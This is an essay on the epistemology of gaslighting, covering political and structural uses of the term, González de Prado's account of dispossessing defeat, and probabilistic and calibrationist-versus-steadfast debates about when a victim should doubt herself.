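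The last kind is the denial of more or less plain facts. Donald Trump spent five years questioning whether Barack Obama was born in the United States, while denying that he was a "birther". In 2016 he accepted that Obama was born there, but said that Hillary Clinton's campaign had started the controversy and that he had finished it. A listener who remembers his earlier statements might conclude that he is lying. But if she admires him, and the people around her behave as if nothing odd has happened, she may wonder whether she misunderstood.

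Rietdijk concedes that suspending judgement is often the best response to many conflicting stories. A citizen can suspend judgement about who fired the missile that hit the plane while trusting her own mind completely, and she may be right that she can't work it out. Rietdijk replies that doubt about one subject can spread to others, especially when politicians repeat their claims for years and tie them to people's political identities. This is plausible, but her evidence consists of examples of what politicians said, which don't show how many citizens came to trust themselves less. She acknowledges that some citizens probably became more confident when a politician attacked their opponents.

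### Can a structure gaslight anyone?

Abramson's view requires a gaslighter to have an aim, and Kirk-Giannini's requires someone who intends to tell the victim something. A health system has no aim regarding the woman in pain after childbirth and doesn't intend to tell her anything, so it can't gaslight her on either view. Defenders of the structural view can answer that the harm to her is the same, and that looking for a guilty individual would distract from its cause.

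Accounts that trace gaslighting to unequal social power are right about the cause, but the word still needs some limit. A fast clock could lead a man to distrust his sense of time, and nobody would say the clock had gaslit him. It seems better to say that people do the gaslighting, sometimes without knowing, and that social structures make it easier. In the film *Gaslight*, Gregory is the one who gaslights Paula, but the law makes him much more dangerous. He threatens her with two doctors who are coming to examine her, and the threat would be empty if doctors couldn't confine a woman on her husband's word.

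Putting it this way also distinguishes inequality from its effect on a person's mind. If the woman in hospital gets too little medicine but remains certain that she is in pain, she is a victim of racism but hasn't lost any trust in herself. Statistics on unequal treatment alone can't show that patients have come to doubt what they feel.

Sweet rejected the political use of the term in 2019. She thought that accusing Trump of gaslighting America went too far, because gaslighting needs a relationship that binds the victim to the perpetrator, and because the public can check facts and spread its own account. Rietdijk answers that trust and dependence are what matter, and that citizens can trust and depend on a president they have never met. They also can't easily check facts if he has persuaded them that scientists and journalists are corrupt. This argument holds for citizens who trust him,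 or whose friends and relatives do. An opponent who thinks he lies constantly may find his speeches maddening, but they are unlikely to make her doubt her memory.

### Whether the word has become too broad

If husbands, bosses, presidents and whole societies can all gaslight people, the word may no longer mean anything specific. Rietdijk partly shares this worry and thinks that using the word lightly would offend victims. She says the label matters less to her than the damage to people's trust in themselves, which the comparison with gaslighting helped her notice.

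By 2022, Sweet had become more relaxed about the term, according to Scientific American. She agrees with critics that people confuse gaslighting with simple lying and humiliation, but she thinks the word does more good than harm because it helps people describe abuse they had found hard to explain. One of them is Chandra, a 50-year-old Black woman whose former husband called her paranoid when she presented evidence of his affairs.

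Even people who have good reason to use the word can come to misapply it. Munch-Jurisic argues in *Are you gaslighting me?* that long exposure to gaslighting can teach someone to expect more of it, until she is apt to hear any challenge to what she says as another attempt. The expectation becomes a bodily and emotional habit, so knowing the definition may not be enough to correct it. Suppose a third colleague wants to support Victoria's complaint and asks her which day James spoke to her in his office. If she has heard enough replies like Susan's, she may mistake the colleague's question for another such reply and lose a useful witness.

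Writers can limit this damage by using separate terms for other wrongs. *You Think You Know Someone* (Henckel, 2025) describes "identification-based injustice", which occurs, for example, when a prejudiced listener dismisses a trans woman's statement that she is a woman. That can be a serious injustice even if she never doubts the statement. Calling it gaslighting would add nothing unless the listener's disbelief was also likely to make her distrust her own judgement.

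### Equals and subordinates

In 2019 Sweet wrote that women don't typically have the cultural, economic and political resources to gaslight men. She thinks anyone can try the same tactics, but that they do serious damage only when backed by unequal power. Men can still be victims, as in her invented example of a white professor in his fifties who takes credit for the ideas of a working-class graduate student of colour and tries to convince him that they were the professor's own. When the student complains, the professor calls him an oversensitive millennial and tells colleagues that he may need leave for his mental health. Sweet says that the professor "feminizes" the student by treating him as irrational. But the professor's control over the student's career seems to explain most of what happens, and would explain it equally well if the professor were a woman.

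The psychiatric cases from 1969 fit poorly with the claim about women and men, because two of the three plots that Barton and Whitehead described were by wives against their husbands. The wives were trying to convince doctors, so these cases support Sweet's idea that institutions can serve as weapons, but they also show that women can sometimes use institutions this way. And the carer who steals from an old woman and blames her memory may be poorer than his victim and employed by her. He has power over her only because he knows where the money went and she doesn't.

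Alex, whom Sweet interviewed for the later study, is a harder case because her relationship seemed equal. She and her fiancée were both women and students, and Alex wasn't afraid of her. The fiancée cheated on her and denied it. When Alex asked questions, the fiancée called her jealous and possessive, traits they both considered toxic, and asked why she didn't value friends as much as she claimed to. Alex stopped eating and sleeping, and began writing down what her partner said in case she later doubted her own memory.

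Sweet's explanation is that an imbalance of power soon developed between them. This is probably true, but it changes the theory, because if gaslighting can create unequal power, it doesn't have to start from it. And if every successful case counts as proof that one person had power over the other, no case could count against the theory. The claim is more informative if it is about inequality that existed beforehand, such as a difference in income, rank or legal status. Alex's case then counts against the idea that such inequality is necessary, though inequality plausibly still makes gaslighting easier to carry out and harder to escape.

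Chandra's marriage shows how unequal power can make gaslighting harder to escape. She had a job, was studying and did all the child care, yet her husband convinced her that she needed him. He would delay paying the bills, then blame her when the electricity company cut off the lights. She stayed for twelve years, and Sweet asks whether she would have stayed that long with more money and help with the children.

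## How induced self-doubt cuts a person off from good reasons

Unequal power can explain why nobody believes a victim and why she can't afford to leave, but not what happens to her own evidence. The flames in Paula's bedroom do sink in the evenings, and this is still as good a sign as ever that someone has lit another lamp in the house. Her memory also works normally, and Hinchman describes her as losing touch with it without having amnesia or dementia. Yet once she has apparently good grounds for thinking she is ill, it seems wrong for her to keep relying on her eyes and memory as before.

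### Jane's sum

Javier González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, studies this puzzle with an example in which nobody lies or manipulates anyone. Jane correctly works out that she owes her friend Olga 55 dollars. She then learns that she has taken a pill that is very likely to make her arithmetic unreliable without her being able to notice, though in fact the pill has had no effect on her.

Most people would say that Jane should stop believing the answer until she can check it some other way. This follows from calibrationism, the view that a person's confidence should match how reliable she has reason to think her reasoning is, even when that reason is misleading. But it seems to conflict with the plausible principle that people should believe whatever their reasons decisively support. Suppose Olga paid 80 dollars for dinner and 30 for a taxi, and the two agreed to split the cost equally.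 Jane knows all this, and it proves that she owes 55 dollars, so her reasons support that answer as decisively as any reasons could.

If Jane kept her answer but admitted that she probably reasoned badly, she would believe both that she owes 55 dollars and that her grounds for believing it are probably worthless, which sounds incoherent. Some philosophers conclude that responding to reasons and being coherent are separate demands that can conflict. González de Prado thinks that Jane can meet both demands and still be cautious.

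### Three explanations that fail

New evidence often changes people's minds without suggesting that they have reasoned badly. David Christensen (2010), in *Higher Order Evidence*, gives the example of an updated weather forecast, which is evidence about the weather and can make someone less confident of sun tomorrow even though she was perfectly rational to expect it. The pill gives Jane no such counter-evidence about the debt, because it doesn't make it any more likely that she owes 45 dollars or 65.

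Jane's original reason is also as strong as it was. Half of 110 is 55 no matter what she has swallowed, and her premises still entail that answer. Her case therefore differs from what philosophers call undercutting, in which new information weakens a reason. For example, a wall's looking red is a weaker reason to think it is red once you learn that a red lamp is shining on it.

A third explanation is that Jane has gained a separate reason to hold off. Suppose a cook believes a sauce contains no nuts and is sure enough to eat it herself. If a guest turns out to have a nut allergy, she needs to check the label, although her evidence about the sauce is the same. Some philosophers think higher stakes can make it wrong to believe something on evidence that used to be good enough. But a mistake about the debt would be no worse for Jane now than before she heard about the pill. González de Prado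 adds that Jane's case for believing the answer seems to have become weaker in itself, which higher stakes wouldn't explain.

### What it takes to have a reason

His solution starts from the fact that a person can be guided only by reasons she has. Mary can choose one of a thousand envelopes. She knows that the first contains 100 dollars, one of the others contains 1,000 dollars, and the rest are empty. Picking one of the others at random would win her about a dollar on average, so she ought to take the first. The fifth envelope may in fact contain the 1,000 dollars, but Mary doesn't know this, so it isn't a reason she has.

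A person can also know a fact without having the reason it provides. If you see Tom eating an apple and don't know that he is allergic to apples, you know the fact that makes it urgent to call an ambulance, but you don't have a reason to call one. A physicist and a visitor to her laboratory can look at the same tracks in a bubble chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, but only the physicist can treat them as a reason to conclude that a certain subatomic event has taken place.

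The physicist has a competence that the visitor lacks. González de Prado, drawing on the philosophers Kurt Sylvan and Errol Lord, understands this competence as a reliable disposition to treat facts of a certain kind as reasons for a certain kind of conclusion when, and only when, they are such reasons. The physicist may still make occasional mistakes. She doesn't need an explicit belief about what counts as a reason, and such a belief wouldn't be enough. If she told the visitor that the tracks support her conclusion, he could believe her and still not understand how.

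To have a reason, a person only has to be in a position to rely on it competently, whether or not she actually does, so she can't get rid of an inconvenient reason by ignoring it. Norm, who is always late and never examines the evidence, might claim that he has no reason to think he is late. But he could look at his watch and draw the obvious conclusion, so he has the reason even though he ignores it.

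### How the reason becomes unavailable

Part of being competent is knowing when not to rely on an ability. A basketball player may be superb at shooting but take a shot whenever she gets the ball, even when a defender is very likely to block it. She is competent at shooting but not at choosing when to shoot. González de Prado thinks that relying on reasons also involves this second, precautionary kind of competence.

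Suppose a coroner finds type O negative blood in samples from a crime scene. She then learns that O negative blood has contaminated 95 percent of the samples in her laboratory, and she can't tell which ones. Hers happen to be clean, and she followed every procedure. A competent coroner would still withdraw the finding, because a habit of sticking to findings in these conditions would usually lead her to misdescribe crime scenes.

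Jane is in the same position once she knows about the pill. If she went on treating her premises as proof of the answer, she would be relying on her arithmetic when she knows it is likely to fail. So she can't rely on the premises competently. Having a reason requires being able to do that, so she no longer has the premises as a reason to believe that she owes 55 dollars. González de Prado calls the news about the pill a dispossessing defeater, because it leaves her reason as strong as before but takes away her ability to use it competently.

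Jane can't get around this by saying she remembers arriving at 55. People often rely on an earlier conclusion without repeating the reasoning, but this conclusion comes from a calculation she did after taking the pill. With no other grounds for the answer, she should suspend judgement. This doesn't conflict with the principle that people should believe what their reasons decisively support, because the principle covers only reasons they have. She is also coherent, since she neither believes the answer nor trusts the calculation.

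She may still have a weaker reason to believe the sum is 55. If she learned that people who take the pill get such sums right 80 percent of the time, her arriving at 55 would be some evidence that the answer is correct. She would then be treating herself like a thermometer that is usually accurate. In everyday life, people don't have to think about themselves this way. González de Prado holds that they can attend to the sum and ignore the mere possibility of being impaired until something specific gives them reason to worry.

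### Paula and the lamps

González de Prado applies this idea to gaslighting in a later essay, *Gaslighting, Humility, and the Manipulation of Rational Autonomy*. Matheson and Lougheed summarize the argument in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same collection. A rationally autonomous person responds to the considerations she sees as reasons, and only to those. If she has significant doubts about her competence to treat something as a reason, she can't use it in her deliberation. So anyone who misleads her into doubting how well she responds to reasons can make her lose access to some of them, and gaslighting is a particularly vivid example of this.

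The account can be extended to the lamps. Paula notices that the flames have sunk and infers that someone has lit the gas elsewhere. Gregory could interfere with either step. If he convinces her that she imagined the change, she no longer knows that the flames sank, so she has nothing to infer from. If he admitted that they sank but convinced her that she draws wild conclusions from trifles, she would still know that they sank but couldn't competently rely on it as a sign that someone was in the attic. González de Prado allows for both kinds of loss but concentrates on the second, which is what happens to Jane. Gregory mostly causes the first, by telling Paula that she imagines things.

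The second kind fits the case of the junior academic whose colleagues told her to have some sympathy for the man who slapped her. She still knows that he did it, but may no longer be able to treat it as a reason to complain. Podosky's second-order gaslighting can take away a reason in the same way, as when the woman is told that an incident was too trivial to be sexual harassment.

The account also explains why Paula doesn't simply conclude that she moved the painting. Losing her reason to think she left it alone doesn't give her a reason to think she moved it, just as the pill doesn't give Jane a reason to think she owes 45 dollars. Paula is left unsure whether she moved it, although Gregory is ready to supply an answer.

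Fear works differently, because Collier gives Pat no evidence that she judges her own life badly when he opens his newspaper. She is still in a position to rely on her reasons for continuing with golf, so she still has them, even if she is too frightened of losing him to think about them. González de Prado's remarks about people who fail to respond to reasons they have support this reading. His later essay might support a different one, because he writes there of significant doubts rather than evidence. If doubt alone can cut a person off from her reasons, Pat could lose hers too once her fear had turned into distrust of her own judgement.

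This difference affects what would help each woman. Paula needs evidence that her mind is sound. As long as Pat is merely afraid, such evidence would tell her nothing new, and assurance that she could manage without Collier would help her more.

### How this differs from a lie

If Dan lies to Nora by saying he paid the rent this morning, he adds a false reason to the ones she has. Once she sees from the bank account that he didn't pay, she can discard his claim and keep using everything else she knew.

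When he says that she has been mixing things up for weeks, he also tells her something false, but its main effect is to make her stop using something true. This can make a weak lie much more powerful. Suppose Nora begins with no view about whether Dan promised to pay this week. Her memory of promises is right 95 percent of the time, and what he says about them is right 80 percent of the time. If she remembers a promise, he denies it and their errors are independent, there is about an 83 percent chance that he made it. Now suppose he has convinced her that her memory is right only half the time. She trusts his word no more than before, but her estimate falls to 20 percent. (The figures are invented.)

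A correction about the rent won't undo this. The bank account can show Nora that Dan hasn't paid, but not that she remembers Sunday correctly. His message from Sunday would help more, because she can read it without relying on her memory of the conversation. Alex, the student in Sweet's study who wrote down what her fiancée said, gave herself reasons of this kind. A gaslighter can dispute these too, by saying that she misheard and wrote down the mistake.

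### When self-trust returns

González de Prado mentions that a person can regain access to a reason by learning certain facts. If Jane learned that she was immune to the pill, for example, she could rely on her proof again at once. She wouldn't need to learn anything more about dinner or the taxi, because her proof was good all along.

Paula's recovery in the film is more complicated, because she learns about herself as well as the house. When Brian Cameron sees the lamps dim and hears the footsteps, he gives her evidence that someone is in the attic and that her eyes and ears work. Knowing that they work should restore her trust in other things she has seen and heard, including things Cameron never witnessed. It is weaker evidence that her memory is reliable, since a woman with perfect eyesight could still forget where she put a brooch. The letter in Gregory's desk is better evidence of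 that, because she had remembered it and he had insisted that it never existed.

The account also explains Paula's relapse that same evening. Just after Paula has been talking to a man, Elizabeth denies that any man has called. This is new evidence that Paula imagines things. Until Cameron walks in, it could undermine her trust even in what she has just seen, although the letter is still in the house and proves as much as before.

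Self-trust can also return without the reasons coming back. Hinchman imagines a version of Delilah's case in which she has short-term memory loss, but the people she talks to mistakenly treat her memory as reliable. They may make her feel as confident as Paula does at the end of the film, but she can't use her memory competently because it isn't reliable. Conversely, a victim may learn that her husband faked all the evidence against her and still hesitate for years, out of habit, to trust what she remembers. On González de Prado's account, she regains her reasons once the evidence against her loses its force, even if she is slow to use them.

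### Setting evidence aside

Jane might argue that the pill can't have affected her, because she calculated that she owes 55 dollars and that answer follows from the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar argument that Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, could make about her fuel. Many philosophers find such reasoning dogmatic, because it uses the calculation in doubt to show that the calculation is sound.

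Christensen's explanation is that people in this position have to bracket some of their evidence. Jane can still recite hers, but she mustn't use it to decide what to believe. How much she has to set aside depends on which ability is in question. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives the example of someone who draws a statistical conclusion and then gets evidence of being bad at statistical thinking. In Hill's third case, the student's peers tell her almost exactly that, so she would have to set aside her statistical argument, but not her memory of being ignored in a seminar.

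González de Prado accepts that Jane should bracket her evidence, and uses dispossession to explain why. Christensen thinks a person who brackets evidence may be responding in the most rational way available and still be violating an epistemic ideal, since she doesn't believe what all her evidence supports. González de Prado thinks she violates no ideal, because she has responded properly to every reason she still has. His account describes more clearly what a gaslighter takes from his victim. If Paula suspends judgement about the lamps, she isn't neglecting a reason, because Gregory has made that reason unavailable to her.

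But some of what Gregory does may be ordinary undercutting. Jane's case excludes undercutting because her premises prove her conclusion, whereas the way a flame looks to Paula doesn't prove that it has sunk. It supports that belief only if she sees normally, so evidence that she hallucinates seems to weaken the support much as the red lamp does. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that support from perception survives such doubts. Whether she is right may depend on what one counts as Paula's reason. How the flame looks to Paula may become weaker evidence, but the fact that it sank is still excellent evidence that someone has lit a lamp, even though she can no longer conclude from how the flame looks that it sank. Gaslighting can therefore involve both kinds of defeat, and dispossession matters most where a gaslighter attacks a person's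 reasoning or her grasp of what counts as a reason.

### The pill did nothing

One could object that Jane never lost any competence. The pill had no effect, so she is as reliable at sums as she was yesterday. If she ignored the warning and paid Olga 55 dollars, she would be right because she can add.

González de Prado can agree that a woman's arithmetic is intact even if she ignores news of a mind-altering pill, because the competence she would fail to show is the precautionary one. He considers the objection that a valid proof can't lead anyone astray, so sticking to this particular answer could never be a mistake. But her habit of ignoring such news would make her cling just as firmly to a wrong answer if she had slipped in a slightly different calculation. Similarly, a basketball player who shoots past a defender may score this time, but her choice of shot is still poor.

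This reply is convincing for Jane, but Paula is a harder case. The contamination in the laboratory was real, and the coroner was lucky. Pills like Jane's presumably do impair most people who take them. But Paula's memory was never in danger of failing, so trusting it whatever Gregory said would have been a very reliable habit over those months. González de Prado says that a person can't rely on a reason competently if she *knows* that she is likely to go wrong, and Paula can't know this, because it isn't true.

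The account can cover Paula only if the risk is one that her evidence suggests, whether or not it is real. This change is reasonable, because leaving a building whenever the fire alarm rings is a sensible habit, even if a prankster set off the alarm this time. The prankster depends on people having that habit, just as Gregory depends on Paula taking signs of her own unreliability seriously. But the change makes competence depend less on how well her faculties work and more on how she handles evidence about them. A critic could fairly say that this is no longer what most people mean by being able to rely on their eyes.

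Philosophers such as Declan Smithies have defended a rival view that avoids part of this problem. They hold that Jane still has justification for her answer but can't believe it in a justified way, because she would have to ignore the warning. On this view, Paula would also still have her justification for believing that the lamps dimmed, but she would be unable to use it properly. That fits the thought that she was right all along. González de Prado objects that if Jane's reasons still support her original answer, her caution lacks support, and it is hard to see how suspending judgement could be justified either.

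### Doubt that spreads

Jane doubts only her arithmetic, so she can still trust her memory of taking the pill and her ability to decide what to do about it. González de Prado says his account works smoothly only for limited doubts like this. If someone seriously doubted even her most basic ways of responding to reasons, she would not be competent to rely on anything. Her responses would then be neither rational nor irrational, like those of someone completely drunk. He doesn't regard this as a special weakness of his view, because good reasons for doubting all one's abilities at once are hard to find.

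Gaslighting can come closer to this extreme than a pill does, since it may go on for years and move from one subject to the next. Abramson claims that a severely gaslit woman isn't just a healthy thinker with a false belief about herself, which fits the extreme case well. If her doubt went that far, we could say on González de Prado's account that she had lost her reasons, but not that suspending judgement was the right response to the ones that remained.

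Gregory would also gain little from making Paula doubt everything. Her evidence that her memory is failing consists largely of things she remembers, such as seeing Gregory apparently put the brooch in her purse and later finding it gone. If she distrusted all her memories, she would lose her grounds for thinking she was ill. Gregory needs her to doubt that she kept the brooch safe while still remembering that he warned her she might lose it.

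## Whether a victim is rational to defer

Gregory can make Paula doubt her memory only if she takes his word about it seriously, and whether she should depends partly on how trustworthy he seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives an example in which someone tells you that you have unknowingly taken a hallucinogenic drug. If he is a practical joker and is smirking, you can ignore him. If he is a trusted friend who doesn't usually joke, you should probably be less confident in some of your beliefs. Gregory seems to Paula like the trusted friend.

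The wife in *Gaslight* could defer to her husband a little or a lot. She could become less sure that the lamps dimmed, come to believe that they didn't, or let him decide whom she sees and which doctors examine her. She might have good reason to become less sure without having good reason to let him make those decisions.

### A worked example

To see how far a careful woman in Paula's position should defer to her husband, suppose she starts out 95 percent sure that her eyes and memory are reliable. If they are, she thinks there is a 3 percent chance that he is manipulating her. She then has three possibilities to consider: she is reliable and he is honest (0.9215), she is reliable and he is manipulating her (0.0285), or she is unreliable (0.05).

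One evening she tells him that the lamps dimmed, and he says they didn't. An honest husband would rarely deny something that a reliable wife had seen, so she gives a denial in that case a probability of 0.02. A manipulator would deny it with probability 0.9, and so would a husband whose wife was seeing things. To update, she multiplies each starting figure by the probability of a denial in that case, then divides by the sum of the three products. For "unreliable", the product is 0.045 and the sum is about 0.089, so the result is 0.51. The table gives the other results, rounded to two places.

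| | Reliable, and he is honest | Reliable, and he manipulates | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| After one denial | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| After two denials | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| After two denials and an outside witness who confirms the dimming | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

After two denials, Paula can be almost certain that something is badly wrong with either her or her husband, and the problem is more likely to be her own mind. Her reasoning so far is sound, but she could listen to Gregory's denials every night for a year without learning which of them it is. A manipulator and the honest husband of a sick woman are equally likely to deny that the lights dimmed, so the ratio between those two possibilities stays the same, and the probability that she is unreliable never rises above 0.64.

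Gregory's staged evidence has the same limit, provided Paula realizes that a manipulator might stage it. If it never occurs to her that a man would steal a brooch from his wife's purse, the empty purse will count heavily against her memory.

Doubting herself doesn't commit her to obeying him. A woman who thinks there is a 36 percent chance that her husband is deceiving her shouldn't let him choose her doctors, even if she thinks it more likely that she is ill. She most needs an opinion from someone he has no influence over.

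### Why isolation matters

Suppose a visitor tells Paula that he saw the lamps dim too. She thinks the probability of his saying this is 0.9 if she is reliable and 0.1 if she isn't. The chance that she is unreliable then drops from 0.63 to 0.16, and the chance that Gregory is manipulating her rises from 0.36 to 0.83. Although the visitor said nothing about Gregory, Paula now has good reason to trust her eyes, and if they are right, only Gregory's dishonesty explains his denials. One such remark therefore threatens his deception more than any amount of arguing with Paula. A second independent witness would reduce the chance that she is unreliable to about 0.02.

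The witness has to be independent. If Nancy, the housemaid, only repeats what Gregory has told her, her opinion should sway Paula no more than another denial from Gregory would. But if Paula believes Nancy is an independent observer, as likely to contradict an unreliable woman as the visitor was to confirm a reliable one, then the probability Paula should give to being unreliable rises from 0.63 to 0.94. A gaslighter therefore benefits from keeping strangers away and surrounding his wife with people he has already talked to.

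*From Doubt to Despair* (Trächtler, 2023) quotes Abramson's defense of women who give way to this sort of pressure. Abramson argues that when several apparently reasonable people all tell a woman she is overreacting, it isn't unreasonable for her to give their shared opinion some extra weight. The calculation supports this argument as long as the woman has no reason to suspect that they all got the opinion from the same source.

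Physical objects can also provide independent evidence. Fine (2026), in *Navigating Morality, Agency, and Emotion in Interpersonal Contexts*, quotes a woman who asked for advice on an internet forum. She kept getting hurt at home, and her boyfriend kept telling her to be less clumsy. A kitchen cupboard door came off and hit her on the head, and she couldn't find the hinge or three of the screws. Days later she found them in her boyfriend's underwear drawer, next to a screwdriver. Clumsiness doesn't explain how they got there, so the discovery, unlike his remarks, distinguishes clumsiness from sabotage. Even so, she wrote that she felt insane bringing it up.

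### Which starting points matter

After a few denials, Paula's initial confidence that all was well hardly matters. What she concludes depends almost entirely on how likely she initially thought it was that she was unreliable, relative to the chance that he was a manipulator. If she had put the chance of manipulation at 10 percent instead of 3, she would think the probability that she was unreliable was only 0.34 after two denials. If she were so in love that she put it at 0.3 percent, that probability would be 0.94, and even after the visitor's remark she would still think her mind was probably failing (0.63).

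Two women can hear the same denials, reason equally well and reach opposite conclusions because they began with different figures. Whether Paula is rational to doubt herself depends on whether her starting figures are reasonable, and she can't learn that from the calculation. She has known Gregory for only two weeks when she marries him, which is a reason to start with less trust in him. But she also has a reason to start with more, since misplacing a brooch is common and husbands who hide jewellery to drive their wives mad are rare.

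More suspicion isn't always better. Hinchman's Donna, who has memory loss and an honest husband, could go through the same calculation, but if she started out very suspicious of him, she would dismiss a warning she needed. An outside witness helps her too, because he is unlikely to confirm her false memories.

Self-doubt also makes later doubts easier to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Andy Egan and Adam Elga in which a teacher with a failing memory believes a student's name is Sarah, then hears someone call her Kate. Suppose he would be ten times as likely to hear this if her name weren't Sarah. If he had trusted his memory and been 99 percent sure of the name, he would still be about 91 percent sure. If news about his memory had already lowered his confidence to 90 percent, he would now be only 47 percent sure. Likewise, a gaslighter who has persuaded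 his victim that she is forgetful can use much weaker evidence the next time.

### When the doubt is about reasoning

The example treats Paula's eyes and memory as instruments. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield explains in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* why this approach works so well for eyesight or a friend's word. Suppose you are confident to degree p that the wall next door is red, and your colour vision gets such things right with probability r. Once the wall looks red to you, your confidence should be pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.9, that comes to about 0.97. If you then learn that your colour vision is no better than a coin toss, r is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.8 again, so you are back where you started. (Some philosophers object to treating perception as an instrument, but the same method works for testimony.)

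Doubts about reasoning are harder to handle. Before takeoff, a pilot can estimate how likely she is to have enough fuel given certain gauge readings. That likelihood doesn't depend on whether she will be short of oxygen when she reads the gauges. So if the readings later indicate enough fuel, then under the ordinary rules for updating she should stay confident about it, even after she learns that her brain may be impaired. Anyone who thinks she should become less confident has to explain why she may depart from those rules.

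The student in Hill's third case faces this problem. Her peers tell her that women can't do the advanced statistics she used to show discrimination. They don't question the figures, and what the figures support doesn't depend on who analyzes them. If she is rational to doubt her conclusion, calculations like Paula's don't explain why.

### The case for becoming less confident

In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield discusses an example adapted from the philosopher Sophie Horowitz. A detective has two suspects for a jewel theft and at first thinks each equally likely to be guilty. After a long night studying the evidence, she correctly concludes that Lucy did it. Her partner, Alex, reminds her that she is always confident after a night like this and that her late-night conclusions have been no better than chance. Calibrationists say that her confidence that Lucy did it should return to 0.5,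 because she has reason to think she is only that reliable.

The detective might reply that the fingerprints and the letter show Lucy is the thief, so the detective must have been lucky enough to reason well tonight. Like Jane's defence of her sum, this reply uses the reasoning in question to show that it was sound. Christensen and others think the detective has to judge her reliability on grounds independent of that reasoning, such as her record and how long she has been awake.

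By the same standard, the student should become less confident if she has good reason to trust what her peers say about her abilities. Nobody could fairly fault her for this afterwards, because she responded properly to the evidence she had about herself, even though her peers' claim about women was false.

Calibrationists don't have to give every critic this much power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga lets a person take into account how absurd the other person's answer seems. If Gregory told Paula that the house had no lamps, she could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with him. But he is careful to accuse her only of things ordinary people do, such as losing a brooch.

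More importantly for gaslighting, Christensen and Katia Vavova think a person must revise a belief when she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken, but not merely because she lacks independent reason to think she is right. Suppose Dan asks Nora how she can be certain she didn't dream Sunday's conversation. She may be unable to prove she didn't without relying on her memory, but he has given her no evidence that she did, so she can keep her belief. This agrees with Spear's rule that only reasons bearing on the truth can justify general self-distrust.

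Thomas Kelly objects that setting evidence aside makes rationality too easy. A student who botched the statistics from the beginning would also set the argument aside once her peers challenged her, and end up with the same modest confidence as the student who did everything correctly. Christensen replies that the two may end up believing the same thing, but the student who made no mistakes has been more rational overall.

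### The case for standing firm

Defenders of the steadfast view think the student can keep believing what her figures support. They argue that their opponents need a rule for when people should stop following their evidence, and that no such rule seems stable. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued this in detail in 2014. Suppose Paula follows the rule "Believe what you see, unless you have good evidence that your eyes are failing." Gregory can then tell her that she is hopeless at judging evidence about her own health. If his remark can undermine her use of the rule, the rule needs another exception, and so does the revised rule.

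Ranking the rules by importance doesn't help, because someone can raise a doubt about the highest rule too. One solution would be a single enormous rule that covers every possible situation and is immune to doubt. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that nobody could grasp such a rule. She also asks why, if some rule can be immune to doubt, the simple rule that Paula began with can't be.

Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a person should base her beliefs about the world on her evidence about the world, and her opinion of her own reasoning on the evidence about that reasoning. On this view, the student would remain confident that her department discriminates while thinking that her argument for this is probably bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "level-splitting" and reserves "steadfast" for people who would dismiss the attack on their reasoning altogether.

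Horowitz argues that level-splitting leads to absurd results. Suppose a level-splitting Paula notes every evening that the lamps have dimmed and that they looked dimmer to her. After thirty evenings, she has recorded thirty cases in which her eyes were right and none in which they were wrong. She concludes that Gregory's worries about her sight were groundless. Her conclusion is true, but she would have reached it in the same way if she had been hallucinating all month.

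Michael Titelbaum avoids this by denying that a rational person can be mistaken about what rationality requires of her. He allows that she can be uncertain about her situation. His view helps some victims more than others. If the student's figures support her conclusion, then on Titelbaum's view she would make a rational error by coming to believe that they don't. But Paula wonders whether she is ill, which is a question about her situation, and Titelbaum's principle doesn't require her to dismiss it.

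Another argument for the steadfast view is about accuracy. Horowitz and Schoenfield have both pointed out that evidence of one's own unreliability predictably misleads someone who reasons perfectly. She has already reached the conclusion the evidence supports, so allowing for a possible mistake can only be expected to take her further from the truth. This is what happens to a gaslighter's ideal victim, whose judgement was good until she started correcting it. But an exhausted detective could use the same argument to excuse her worst mistakes, since bad reasoning often feels like good reasoning.

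Each view supports one of two things that people want to say about victims. Calibrationists can say that a woman who gives way to excellent fake evidence hasn't been foolish, but to avoid criticizing a woman who holds out against it, they would have to find some evidence in her favour that the gaslighter overlooked. Steadfast theorists can say that the woman who holds out hasn't been dogmatic and was entitled to her belief all along, but to avoid blaming the woman who gives way, they would have to treat her mistake as understandable.

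The disagreement affects Paula less than the student. Steadfast theorists generally accept the ordinary rules for updating, and those rules already give Paula reason to doubt her eyes. (Lasonen-Aarnio would probably disagree, since she thinks perception goes on supporting a belief in spite of such doubts.)

### Schoenfield on deferring to doubt

Schoenfield thinks that people who want to know the truth can't reason their way to an answer about when to set a belief aside. Often they don't have to. For example, you hear a story about a house fire on your way to work and wonder whether you left the stove on. Then you remember that you cleaned the stove just before you left, and would have noticed if it had been on. You have doubted your belief that the stove is off, in the sense of asking whether you could reach it without assuming it, and you have recovered it.

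The tired detective can't recover her belief about Lucy once she sets aside her night's work, and many people think she should give it up. But people also can't recover their belief that the sun will rise tomorrow once they set aside the assumption that the future will resemble the past, and hardly anyone gives up that belief. A calibrationist who isn't a sceptic about everything needs to explain why the two cases differ.

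The proposal from Christensen and Vavova seems to do this. The detective's record gives her a reason to think she is wrong, whereas someone who sets aside all her assumptions about the future has no reason to think anything about the sunrise. Schoenfield accepts that this may be a truth about rationality, but objects that it can't guide someone who is deciding whether to give up a belief and cares only about getting things right.

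Whether the detective should give up her belief that Lucy is guilty depends on whether she has already set her reasoning aside. If she hasn't, she still has the fingerprints and the letter, which are evidence that she got it right tonight, and giving up her belief would be like deferring to someone who knows less than she does. If she has, nothing she is willing to rely on favours Lucy's guilt over the other suspect's, so she should be undecided. It makes no difference whether she has a reason to think she is wrong or merely lacks a reason to think she is right.

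Schoenfield argues that a person either relies on the reasoning or doesn't, so the victim can't stay neutral by leaving undecided whether to use it. If it is unclear whether she is relying on it, it is also unclear what she should conclude, and that gives her no reason to favor one conclusion over the other.

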